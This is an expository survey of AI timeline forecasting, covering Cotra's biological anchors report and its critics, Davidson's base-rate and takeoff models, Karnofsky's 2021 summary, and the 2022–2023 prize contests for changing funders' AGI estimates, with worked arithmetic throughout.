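| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network slightly more powerful than a brain learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but learns from examples lasting years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
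| Medium horizon | The same network as in the short-horizon case learns from examples lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network learns from examples lasting months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes more than any anchor implies | | 10% |

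Cotra calculated the evolution figure by assuming that 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment, each with the brainpower of a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second), and multiplying their combined computation by 10¹⁶ seconds. She used the figure to allow generously for the possibility that engineers would do no better than natural selection. If even that much computation was too little, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

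At the other end, a brain running for 32 years does about 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, its StarCraft program. Summaries often quote that raw number as the lifetime anchor, but Cotra raised it a thousandfold, partly because existing models needed far more data than a person takes in during a lifetime, and partly because babies may be born with useful knowledge from evolution. She then gave less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since if so little were enough, one of them would probably have built transformative AI already and profited from it. This brought the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

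She put the genome anchor to a similar test. If it were right, training a model that picked up new video games as quickly as a person should have cost a little over $2 million. People had tried to build such models and failed, which she counted as substantial evidence against the anchor. She gave the medium-horizon hypothesis the most weight because she expected researchers to find ways to shorten the training examples from months to hours, though perhaps not to seconds.

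#### When supply meets need

The second half of the model asks when anyone could pay. Three trends close the gap:

- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until they have cut it by a factor of between 100 and 100,000.
- The price of computation halves every two and a half years from a 2020 level of about $1 for 10¹⁷ FLOP, and levels off after a millionfold fall.
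- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

The medium-horizon anchor shows how algorithms, hardware and spending combine. Its 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost $300 quadrillion at 2020 prices. By 2025, better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce this to about $13 quadrillion, 13 million times the $1 billion budget. After that, better algorithms narrow the gap by a factor of 1.41 a year, cheaper hardware by 1.32 and higher spending by 1.41, or about 2.6 combined. At that pace, the budget covers the cost after 17 years, in 2042.

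The overall median is later because Cotra puts 35% of the weight on possibilities that need far more computation than this, and because the improvements slow as they near their limits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarizes the full result in *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) as roughly an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra also ran the model with aggressive inputs, which moved the median to 2036, and with conservative inputs, which moved it to 2100.

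The model put the date decades away because it combined a very large computing requirement with growth in available computing power that was fast by ordinary standards but slow relative to the gap. Cotra thought the model overstated the probability of transformative AI by early dates, because it ignored obstacles such as regulation, and understated the probability by later dates, because researchers would by then have found routes that didn't depend on scaling up 2020 methods.

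### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky's December 2021 essay, which the previous section quoted on the harm of naming years, mostly attacks the idea that forecasters can use biology to predict when AI will arrive. He wrote it as a series of imagined conversations with forecasters, starting with Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, projected that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and expected strong AI at around that time. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, almost exactly as he forecast, but strong AI did not arrive with them.

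Yudkowsky explained the failure by arguing that the date of AGI depends on three factors. The first is the computing power available, which people can graph. The second is how much researchers know about building minds, which is much harder to graph. The third is how much computing power AGI would take at each level of knowledge, and he thought we know almost nothing about this. Forecasting the available computing power correctly therefore doesn't help someone who is guessing at the other two factors.

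He also denied that the brain's computing power is a natural threshold for AGI. He repeated his point from 2001 that fast chips could do much of the brain's parallel work in sequence, and added that neurons are noisy, so the brain needs extra work to reach a precision that transistors have by default. By his estimate, the brain also uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation. He was confident that someone who really understood intelligence could build a human-level mind with less computation than a brain uses. But he thought nobody in 2021 had that understanding, so the first AGI might well need more, and biology couldn't be used to predict whether it would.

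Yudkowsky's best-known argument is an analogy with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. He thought people would say the same about computation if they knew how brains and future AGIs used it. In his view, counting the operations in all of evolution, as somebody on the internet had done by about 2006, repeated Moravec's mistake with a bigger number.

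Karnofsky replied later that month that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report did not make. He was right about the comparison with Moravec, since Cotra did not assume that a computer as powerful as a brain would automatically be intelligent. She separated the computation needed to run a model from the computation needed to train it, spread her estimate for training over more than 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and let it fall as knowledge improved. The watts analogy is also weaker than it looks. By 2020 there was good evidence that neural networks improve predictably with more computation, and that several old methods had started to work only once researchers could run them at scale. Nobody had found anything similar for electricity. Computation was therefore a reasonable thing to measure, even if the brain was a poor guide to how much would be enough.

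The remaining objection is about knowledge. Cotra's model included the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation required, but that rate was uncertain. Yudkowsky expected people to find entirely new methods well before 2050, which would make Cotra's dates predictably too late.

#### One spreadsheet, two dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Commenting on the draft, he called it the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines. He compared it to a climate model, and other methods to extending a line of past temperatures. People who expected data to run out or progress to speed up could change the inputs. He did so and, as he remembers it, got a median of about 2030.

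Years later, Yudkowsky asked Kokotajlo why, if the model could produce either 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that his intuition came first and the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Both have a point. The model is too flexible to settle the date, but it can turn a disagreement between hunches into one about particular quantities, some of which people can measure, including the pace of algorithmic progress.

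### Moore's law, mixed anchors and bounds

The blogger nostalgebraist made a different criticism in February 2022, arguing that the report essentially depended on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue indefinitely. On this argument, if the long-running fall in the price of computing power never stops, people will eventually be able to afford any amount of computation, including a rerun of evolution, and most of the report's biology adds little to the forecast.

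Alexander replied, in a 2026 retrospective on the report, that cheaper chips were one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth. That comparison is too quick, because meteor strikes are rare, whereas the fall in chip prices had already slowed by 2020, as Cotra acknowledged when she bet on a return to the faster trend. But nostalgebraist was complaining more broadly that a model with dozens of parts could depend on one or two loosely estimated numbers. He briefly mentioned algorithmic progress as a second example, which turned out to matter more than his main argument.

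David Roodman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, reviewed a draft in April 2020. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* mainly criticizes the report's "ecumenical" approach. Cotra gave each anchor a probability weight and added up the results, which keeps the full spread from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹. If the anchors were independent measurements of the same quantity, the standard method would be to combine them into a narrower estimate, with the more precise ones counting for more. Cotra's approach makes sense if the anchors are rival theories, at most one of which is right, but it makes the median depend directly on the weights, which she described as debatable and dependent on intuition.

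In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the report very useful. He reasoned that brute force is the most wasteful way to build transformative AI. If people can afford to train a model as powerful as a brain, by trial and error, on long and difficult tasks, it would be surprising if nothing cheaper had worked by then. He argued that estimating when brute force becomes affordable therefore gives a rough latest date, and that the report supports the claim that transformative AI will more likely than not arrive this century.

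The report holds up as a defence of a rough latest date for AGI, and an early arrival would not count against it. But a rough latest date is little help in choosing between 2030 and 2050. Cotra also had not offered her median only as a bound. She later wrote that the model's results had been roughly close to her own all-things-considered probabilities at the time.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. In two years, the time left until her median date had fallen from about 30 years to about 18. She posted the update in August, nearly four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

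Cotra's forecast changed partly because she had begun to picture AI that could automate AI research, reasoning that such a system would soon bring about the rest. That is less demanding than doing everything in the economy, and programming suits machine learning unusually well because examples are plentiful and feedback is quick. This focus also made her doubt that a model would have to learn new skills over months, as people do, so the anchors with short horizons looked more plausible. She also allowed for AI speeding up research and attracting investment before it became fully transformative. Finally, deep learning had kept improving with scale, with no clear sign that it was about to stop.

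Commenters gave reasons to expect AGI both later and sooner than the report did. One compared the report's 22 trillion training examples with an estimate that the public internet held about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable text. Another asked whether governments would let machines take over managing the economy, and said that if regulation held AI back by 20 years, every forecast that ignored it would look bad. A third asked whether Cotra still thought algorithms doubled in efficiency only every two and a half years, because researchers who followed the data were now saying one year.

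### Where the decades went

Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, published a model in January 2023 that accounted more fully for AI's effect on its own development. Cotra's original model has algorithms and chips improve at rates fixed in advance, while Davidson's has AI gradually take over the work of improving them, so that each advance speeds up the next. Davidson was mainly studying takeoff, but his model also produces a date, and the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

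John Crox checked the model's inputs in 2025 against Epoch AI's measurements of what had happened since 2020 and its projections for the next few years. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model gave 2030. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used Crox's comparison to work out what had gone wrong with Cotra's report.

By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. They were close on spending and the price of chips, even though they wrote before the boom in data centres. They left out the trend towards longer training runs, which added a little to the growth. Their largest error was on algorithms, where they expected a gain of about 30% a year and Epoch put it at 200%, a tripling.

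As a simplified example, suppose AGI requires 10¹² times the effective compute of the largest models of 2020. The number of years needed to reach that level is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to close the gap | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth that Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| The same, with algorithms improving 1.7 times a year | 4.7 times | 18 | 2038 |
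| The same, with algorithms improving 3 times a year | 8.3 times | 13 | 2033 |
| Epoch's figures throughout | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

The corrected growth rate shortens the wait by ten years, and algorithmic progress alone accounts for more than eight of them. The top row assumes somewhat faster growth than the original report did, since Cotra's own inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.6 times a year. At that rate the gap would take 28 or 29 years to close.

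This simplification assumes constant growth, which can't last for ever, and Cotra set a ceiling on each of her three trends. Shortages of training data or electricity might slow growth, or AI might speed up its own development, as Davidson supposed. Most importantly, nobody knows whether the gap is 12 orders of magnitude. Measured from GPT-3, it is about 8 on the short-horizon anchor and 15 on the long-horizon one. Closing these gaps at 3.6 times a year would take 14 and 27 years.

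Alexander played down the choice of anchor, because keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the model's answer. The high and low anchors happen to cancel out in the average, but anyone who was sure of one of the outer anchors would have got a very different date. He also argued that progress had ruled out the short-horizon anchor, since AI could by then do tasks that take people an hour and still wasn't AGI. This seems to confuse two meanings of "horizon". Cotra's is the length of the examples a model learns from, while the one reported by the evaluator METR is the length of the tasks a model can complete. The short-horizon hypothesis was that training on short examples might be enough for long tasks.

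#### One paper on image recognition

Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that of the model's four main components, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained successive image-recognition programs to match the performance AlexNet had achieved in 2012. The best program of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

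She then lengthened that to two to three years for most anchors. She reasoned that researchers had been able to work directly on image recognition, but could not practise on a transformative task that no machine had yet done. The argument was sensible, but it led her to adjust in the wrong direction. Later research found that the measured pace of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is slow on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task, unlike improving the best models in the world.

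The study she relied on introduced more error than her adjustment to it. The study's halving time of 16 months is a gain of about 1.7 times a year, shown in the second row of the table. Had she used that figure unadjusted, the simplified date would have been four years earlier, but still five years later than with the tripling that Epoch measured. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a later EA Forum post that considered her too cautious, argues for a halving time of between 1.3 and 2.3 years. That is still much too slow, since tripling every year means halving in under eight months.

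In 2022 Alexander had tested the model by putting his own assumptions into Cotra's spreadsheet, but the test did not reveal the problem. He made algorithms improve faster, but he also made chips improve more slowly, cut the limit on spending to a tenth and changed the weights on the anchors. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he remarked that the changes "don't really do much". Several of them pulled in opposite directions, so the test showed little about how sensitive the date was to any one of them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had identified the underlying fault the same year. The model treated its growth rates as single fixed values, so its forecast was more certain than it should have been. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now regard as the middle of the range.

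Alexander thought Yudkowsky was partly right. In his view, the new method that Yudkowsky expected to upset the calculation has not appeared, and progress has been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky had also reasoned that either deep learning would pay off early or people would look for something better, and that both led to dates before 2050. Deep learning does seem to have paid off early. He had also said that forecasters couldn't graph the growth of knowledge, which was the source of the largest error. Epoch has since graphed it, at least roughly, which counts against the idea that it was unknowable.

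Measurements since 2020 have refuted Cotra's growth rates, but the 2030 date produced by correcting them is itself a model's forecast, and it keeps her guesses about how much computation is enough. By December 2026 the world economy was growing far slower than 20% a year, so someone who uses her strict definition can still defend a date in the 2040s, though not with the numbers she used to reach it.

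### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs

In December 2025 Yudkowsky asked LessWrong's users to correct him if he was wrong that, before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy had worked from a median AGI date more than 30 years away and a chance of AI ruin below 10%. He also asked whether anyone at Open Philanthropy who expected AGI sooner, or thought AI more dangerous, had been able to direct substantial sums, and whether the organisation had ever put its reputation behind such views.

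He blamed the funder, Open Philanthropy, more than Cotra for the biological anchors report, because he preferred to blame the people who select and reward an opinion rather than the person they select for holding it. He wrote that he would not have objected to the report if Open Philanthropy had labelled it as obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on. He also thought that long timelines had damaged the research. He argued that a funder that tells applicants the danger is probably remote, and that it is paying for papers just in case, gets papers that do more harm than good.

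People who had worked at or with Open Philanthropy disputed most of this. One wrote that many staff had median timelines under 30 years, put the risk above 10%, and gave extra attention to early and dangerous scenarios because they thought money could do the most there. This person thought most of the AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at such scenarios, but wasn't sure how to measure this. Another objected that the staff of the time were little like the cautious bureaucrats Yudkowsky described.

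People also argued about the timing of Davidson's model, which came out two months after ChatGPT. A cynic might have suspected the organisation of delaying its release until early dates became respectable. Someone who helped build the model replied that a basic version was running in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that Davidson spent the following year adding features and dealing with reviewers' comments.

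Cotra's median in 2020 was almost exactly 30 years away, and although she called the report a personal draft, Karnofsky publicized it widely. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), from his blog Cold Takes, describes it, with caveats, as the forecast he finds "most informative". An outsider in 2021 could fairly conclude that people at the top of Open Philanthropy took a date around 2050 seriously. But Cotra's revision, with a median 18 years away, appeared on LessWrong before ChatGPT was released, so at least one prominent employee had publicly abandoned the long estimate by then.

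It is much harder to say whether the estimates influenced funding. Karnofsky's 2016 argument for funding AI safety required only a 10% chance within 20 years, and Cotra's 2020 figure of 15% by 2036 was enough to support it. A funder that spends mostly on the early scenarios might make much the same grants whether its median is 2040 or 2050. But it might have spent more, or sooner, if it had thought the early scenarios likely.

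One participant recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep quiet about it. They feared that saying so openly would convince others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If the recollection is accurate, the published estimates were later than what some of the organisation's advisers privately believed, and outsiders like Yudkowsky could not have known. Checking it would require the staff's forecasts and grant discussions from those years, and the people defending Open Philanthropy in the thread were mostly working from memory.

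## Karnofsky's 2021 summary, base rates, and the prizes for changing funders' estimates

Open Philanthropy's staff wrote several reports on when transformative AI might arrive, including one on biological anchors. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, by then the organisation's co-chief executive, combined them into a single forecast. His *AI Timelines* put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The 2036 figure had hardly changed since his 2016 estimate, but he could now support it with technical reports, most of which outside experts had reviewed.

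Karnofsky now defined transformative AI more loosely, as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He mainly had in mind AI that could automate the human work behind scientific and technological progress. Three of his sources gave probabilities.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
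| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Base rates | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

Karnofsky admitted that the sources were forecasting slightly different things. He thought each of their targets was at least as hard to reach as his own, so their probabilities were, if anything, too low for his target.

He used the rest of his evidence to argue that forecasting transformative AI this century didn't require extraordinary proof. One report extrapolated the long-run growth of the world economy and projected that growth would pass 30% a year some time between 2043 and 2065. Another found no good economic reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. Such forecasts did face a heavy burden of proof at the time. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has recalled that human-level AI before 2050 used to be a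 bold claim, and that a 2016 post spent 8,500 words justifying a chance of just over 10% by 2036.

### A base rate from 64 years of failure

The lowest row of probabilities comes from a method that deliberately ignores what AI can do. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Since then, this person has learned only how much effort has gone into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

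The simplest answer uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every possible value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without success, so the chance of success was 1 in 66 for 2021 and about 20% by the end of 2036.

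Davidson rejected this because of what the rule implies about 1956. It gives the first AI researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in one year and a 91% chance within ten. Even after 64 failures, some of that absurd early optimism is left in the answer. He therefore replaced the 50% with a number that the forecaster has to choose, the first-trial probability. If that probability is 1/N, then after n failures:

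chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (N + n/v)

The quantity v reflects how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. When v is high, failures barely shift that estimate. Davidson mostly set v to 1.

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 300. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year has dropped to 1 in 364. If that year fails too, the chance becomes 1 in 365, and so on. The chance of failing in all 16 years to 2036 is

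363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

because everything in between cancels. The chance of at least one success is the remaining 16/379, or 4.2%.

By the same formula, the median date for AGI is 2383, but the chance of AGI within 16 years is still about one in 24. A forecaster using it in 1956 would have given the next 16 years a 5.1% chance, so 64 years without AGI lowered the estimate by less than one percentage point. Davidson concluded that the failures so far can't justify a figure much below 5%. Anyone who gives a lower figure must have believed from the outset that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

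He also considered the objection that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, which would add thousands of failed trials and cut the estimate from 4.2% to 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. If each year is weighted by the number of people alive, all the years before 1956 count as only 168 trials, and the chance by 2036 is 2.9%.

#### From 4% to 8%

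Davidson chose 1 in 300 by looking at other ambitious projects. He listed 11 major achievements of science and engineering, which had taken a median of 75 years. Because the list left out failures, he cautiously gave a serious field a 25% chance of reaching a central goal within a century, which works out at 1 in 300. Famous mathematical conjectures pointed to about 1 in 170, though he doubted that proving one is much like building AGI. He called all of this evidence fairly weak and thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable.

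Davidson's central estimate was higher than 4% because calendar years are a poor measure of effort. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. When he counted each 1% increase in the total work done by researchers as a trial, each year contained more trials and the estimate rose to 8%. When he counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of training compute instead, it rose to 15%, partly because he gave some weight to starting the count much later. He then gave each of the three versions a 30% weight, put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible, and adjusted the weights for the failures so far. This gave 7.5%, which he rounded to 8%.

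| First-trial probability and other inputs | Calendar years | Researchers' work | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, with slow growth in effort | 1.5% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 in 300, with middling growth | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 1 in 100, with fast growth | 9% | 15% | 22% |
| As in the row above, but with a late start such as 2000 | 12% | 25% | 28% |

*Chance of AGI by 2036.*

Davidson's overall range was 1% to 18%, and he acknowledged setting the weights by intuition. Some other inputs were also debatable. For example, his central case assumed that the largest training run of 2036 would cost $1 billion, a sum his colleague Cotra's model projected for 2025.

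The method's main weakness is that it counts a decade in which AI learned to write software as a failure, just like a decade in which AI barely improved. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central figure for 2036 would fall to 4.6%. AGI in his sense did not arrive by then, so his formula gave a lower estimate while most forecasters were raising theirs. One LessWrong user dismissed the method as useless, because nobody can say what the "first trial" of AGI research was or how likely it was to succeed. That is too harsh, because the method is a good answer to someone who thinks AGI within 16 years is too outlandish to deserve a probability of even a few per cent, though it is a poor way to pick a date.

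### How Karnofsky weighted his sources

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, written by a team of effective altruists for a 2022 competition in criticising influential ideas, compared the figures in Karnofsky's summary with the original reports and found them accurate apart from small rounding differences. The team then fitted curves to the three sources and averaged them, which gave a 19% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 40% by 2060 and 74% by 2100. They judged his forecast reasonable, but asked him to define transformative AI more concretely and explain how much weight he gave each source. They also noted that six of the nine pieces behind his table came from Open Philanthropy itself.

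The request about weights mattered more than the mild verdict suggests. An unweighted average of the three sources in Karnofsky's table is just under 40% by 2060 and 57% by 2100, both about ten percentage points below his own figures. He must have given the base rates less weight than the other two sources. This was defensible, because the base rates leave out most of the evidence, and he had put them under the burden of proof rather than with the probability estimates. But he never stated the weights, so readers couldn't tell how much of the 50% came from the reports rather than his own judgement.

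### Acting without a consensus

Karnofsky accepted that no expert consensus supported his numbers, but argued that none contradicted them either, because the question had no field of experts. He compared relying on AI researchers alone to asking solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. He thought the researchers had some of the relevant knowledge, but that building a technology was different from forecasting its arrival.

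Karnofsky had some sympathy for readers who found the discussion small, homogeneous and insular, and who suspected that clever people were telling themselves a story about their place in history. He disagreed only with their conclusion that everyone should wait until hundreds or thousands of experts agreed. If transformative AI is a few decades away, waiting for a new field to mature would use up much of the time available to prepare. Someone who insists on consensus will also never be among the first to act on anything important. He was willing to run "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" rather than wait.

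These are reasons to act on the forecast, but they give a suspicious reader no new reason to believe it. His remaining argument addresses the suspicion more directly by invoking Cunningham's Law, which holds that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. Open Philanthropy had turned vague hunches into detailed reports partly so that experts could criticize them, and he hoped that more publicity would bring better criticism. That works only if people with good objections bother to raise them.

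### Paying people to disagree

In September 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probabilities about AGI and offered large prizes to anyone whose analysis changed them.

| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
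| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |
| Extinction or a similar catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

The fund said people sometimes called this kind of speculation "really dumb" and claimed that experts could easily explain its errors if they bothered to. The prizes would test that claim. The fund would judge the entries itself, but a panel of superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) could award $200,000 or more to an entry they thought the fund had wrongly passed over.

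The probabilities came from Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, and he did not reach them independently of Open Philanthropy. He cited Davidson's 8% and a spread of possible computing requirements much like Cotra's. Impressed by progress in deep learning, he also said he couldn't rule out AGI within five to ten years. The similar forecasts from Karnofsky, Cotra and Beckstead are therefore not three independent estimates.

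FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, before the contest's deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would be paid. Open Philanthropy soon announced its own contest, partly so that people who had already started entries would not have wasted their effort.

Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for six essays on either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Its judges, anonymous members of staff, put the chance of AGI by 2043 at from about 10% to about 45%. An essay could win by changing those estimates, by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution, or by showing more clearly what people disagreed about.

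### Ten steps to 0.4%

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered this contest with their paper putting the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, but did not win. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had done well in several forecasting competitions, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 for AI to do most human work for less than $25 an hour, and estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened.

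| Step | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
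| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

They gave the algorithms only 60% because 20 years is not long and AI scientists have often been overconfident. Their doubts about learning concerned physical tasks. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself overnight because a computer can simulate the board perfectly and determine who has won. Nobody can simulate traffic that well, so companies building self-driving cars have had to send out fleets and pay people to supervise them. They gave their lowest estimate, 16%, to running costs because they thought efficiency would have to improve by about five orders of magnitude.

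The paper concedes that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Yudkowsky had earlier named this problem the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive and gave him a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which is about what six 50% chances multiply to. Trump won the nomination. People are rarely comfortable giving any single step a 95% chance, so the more steps a forecaster lists, the less likely the outcome appears.

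The multiplication itself is valid. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given that the first has happened*. This holds however closely the two are connected, as long as the forecaster estimates the second chance by imagining a world in which the first has happened. Sanders insisted that they had done this. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, was well above what they would have given without assuming success in the earlier steps.

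Commenters on the EA Forum doubted that they had gone far enough. One argued that AI could automate research on computers before it mastered physical work, and could then help solve robotics. The same commenter objected that success in one area can offset disappointment in another, so very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips. The commenter compared requiring every area to do well to estimating the chance that five scores add up to more than average by requiring each to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 when the true chance is 1 in 2. Sanders replied that only AGI's less capable predecessors could help build the chips needed to create it, and he did not expect them to make building factories and power stations dramatically faster.

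Another commenter objected to the 62% combined chance that the paper gives its five derailments, which include war and pandemics. If the first five steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then in the few cases where they do happen, they will probably be complete only just before the deadline, leaving little time for a derailment. Sanders answered that the derailments would come earlier and delay the other steps. But a world in which the first five steps are complete by 2043 has already escaped most of the derailments, so counting them again is a mistake. It is not a large one, since removing all five raises the result only from 0.4% to 1.1%.

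Small errors that all point the same way matter much more. The ten estimates have a geometric mean of 58%. If it were 79%, the answer would be 10%, the bottom of the range among Open Philanthropy's judges. So a forecaster who was moderately too pessimistic at each step would end up 25 times too low overall, without any single estimate looking unreasonable. The paper is useful as a list of obstacles, several of which other forecasters had ignored, but its method is not precise enough to distinguish a 0.4% chance from a chance of several per cent.

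### What interest rates implied

The contest had 135 entries. Of the six winners, only *AGI and the EMH*, by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, was mainly about timelines, according to Schukraft (2023) in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The paper shared first prize. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that market prices already reflect the information available to investors.

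They argue that people who expect to be far richer in the future have less reason to save today, so if investors expected AI to bring explosive growth soon, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract their money. Investors who expected AI to kill everyone soon would also have little reason to save. Either expectation should therefore raise long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation). Those rates were not high, so investors were not expecting AGI within about 30 years. Either the investors were right, or the market was making an enormous mistake that anyone who knew better could profit from.

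A standard economic formula gives an idea of the size of the effect:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (growth × aversion to uneven income) + yearly risk of extinction

With 1% for impatience, 2% growth, an aversion of 1 and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. It would be 21% if everyone expected 20% growth, and 13% if they expected 2% growth and a 10% annual risk of extinction. Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky relied on similar reasoning.

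The prize surprised several people who commented on Schukraft's announcement. Daniel Eth thought it was already obvious that markets weren't expecting AGI, because AI companies' shares would otherwise have been far more expensive. Geoffrey Miller doubted that investors who struggled to value cryptocurrencies could put a price on superintelligence. Sanders defended the essay. He counted the disbelief of people with a lot of money at stake as some evidence that AGI was not near, though he admitted that the market had recently mispriced the chipmaker Nvidia. He added that a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of the gains from a doubled world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion, and that AI companies were investing nowhere near enough to suggest they believed they had such a chance. He wrote this before most of the boom in data centres.

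Matthew Barnett raised a more fundamental objection, questioning whether a belief in AGI would raise interest rates at all. Investors who expected AGI might want to save more, perhaps because they expected longer lives or feared missing out on extreme wealth, and more saving pushes rates down. If a belief in AGI could move rates in either direction, low rates are weak evidence of what investors believe.

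Barnett still agreed with Eth that market prices did not reflect an expectation of AGI. The dispute was over how much weight to give those prices. The essay suggested testing this by seeing whether people who disagreed with the market could make money. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of Open Philanthropy's record, described in the previous section, said that some of its advisers had earned outsized returns by betting on faster AI progress than other investors expected. If so, investors had underestimated the pace of progress, though this does not settle whether AGI will arrive within 30 years.

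### Which side won the money

Yudkowsky complained in 2025, in the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, that Open Philanthropy had predictably given all the contest's prize money to people who argued for longer timelines and lower risk, when he believed the truth lay in the other direction. He saw this as the behaviour of a bureaucracy that wanted to look daring without hearing anything more extreme than its own opinions.

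He was right about who won. The essay on interest rates argued against early AGI, and the other five winners gave reasons to worry less about catastrophe. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters had been more sceptical than Open Philanthropy's staff. Asked about the pattern, Schukraft said it was no surprise that the best challenges to the organisation's views were more sceptical than those views. But entrants could also have argued for a higher probability of AGI by 2043, since even the judge with the earliest timeline put it at only about 45%.

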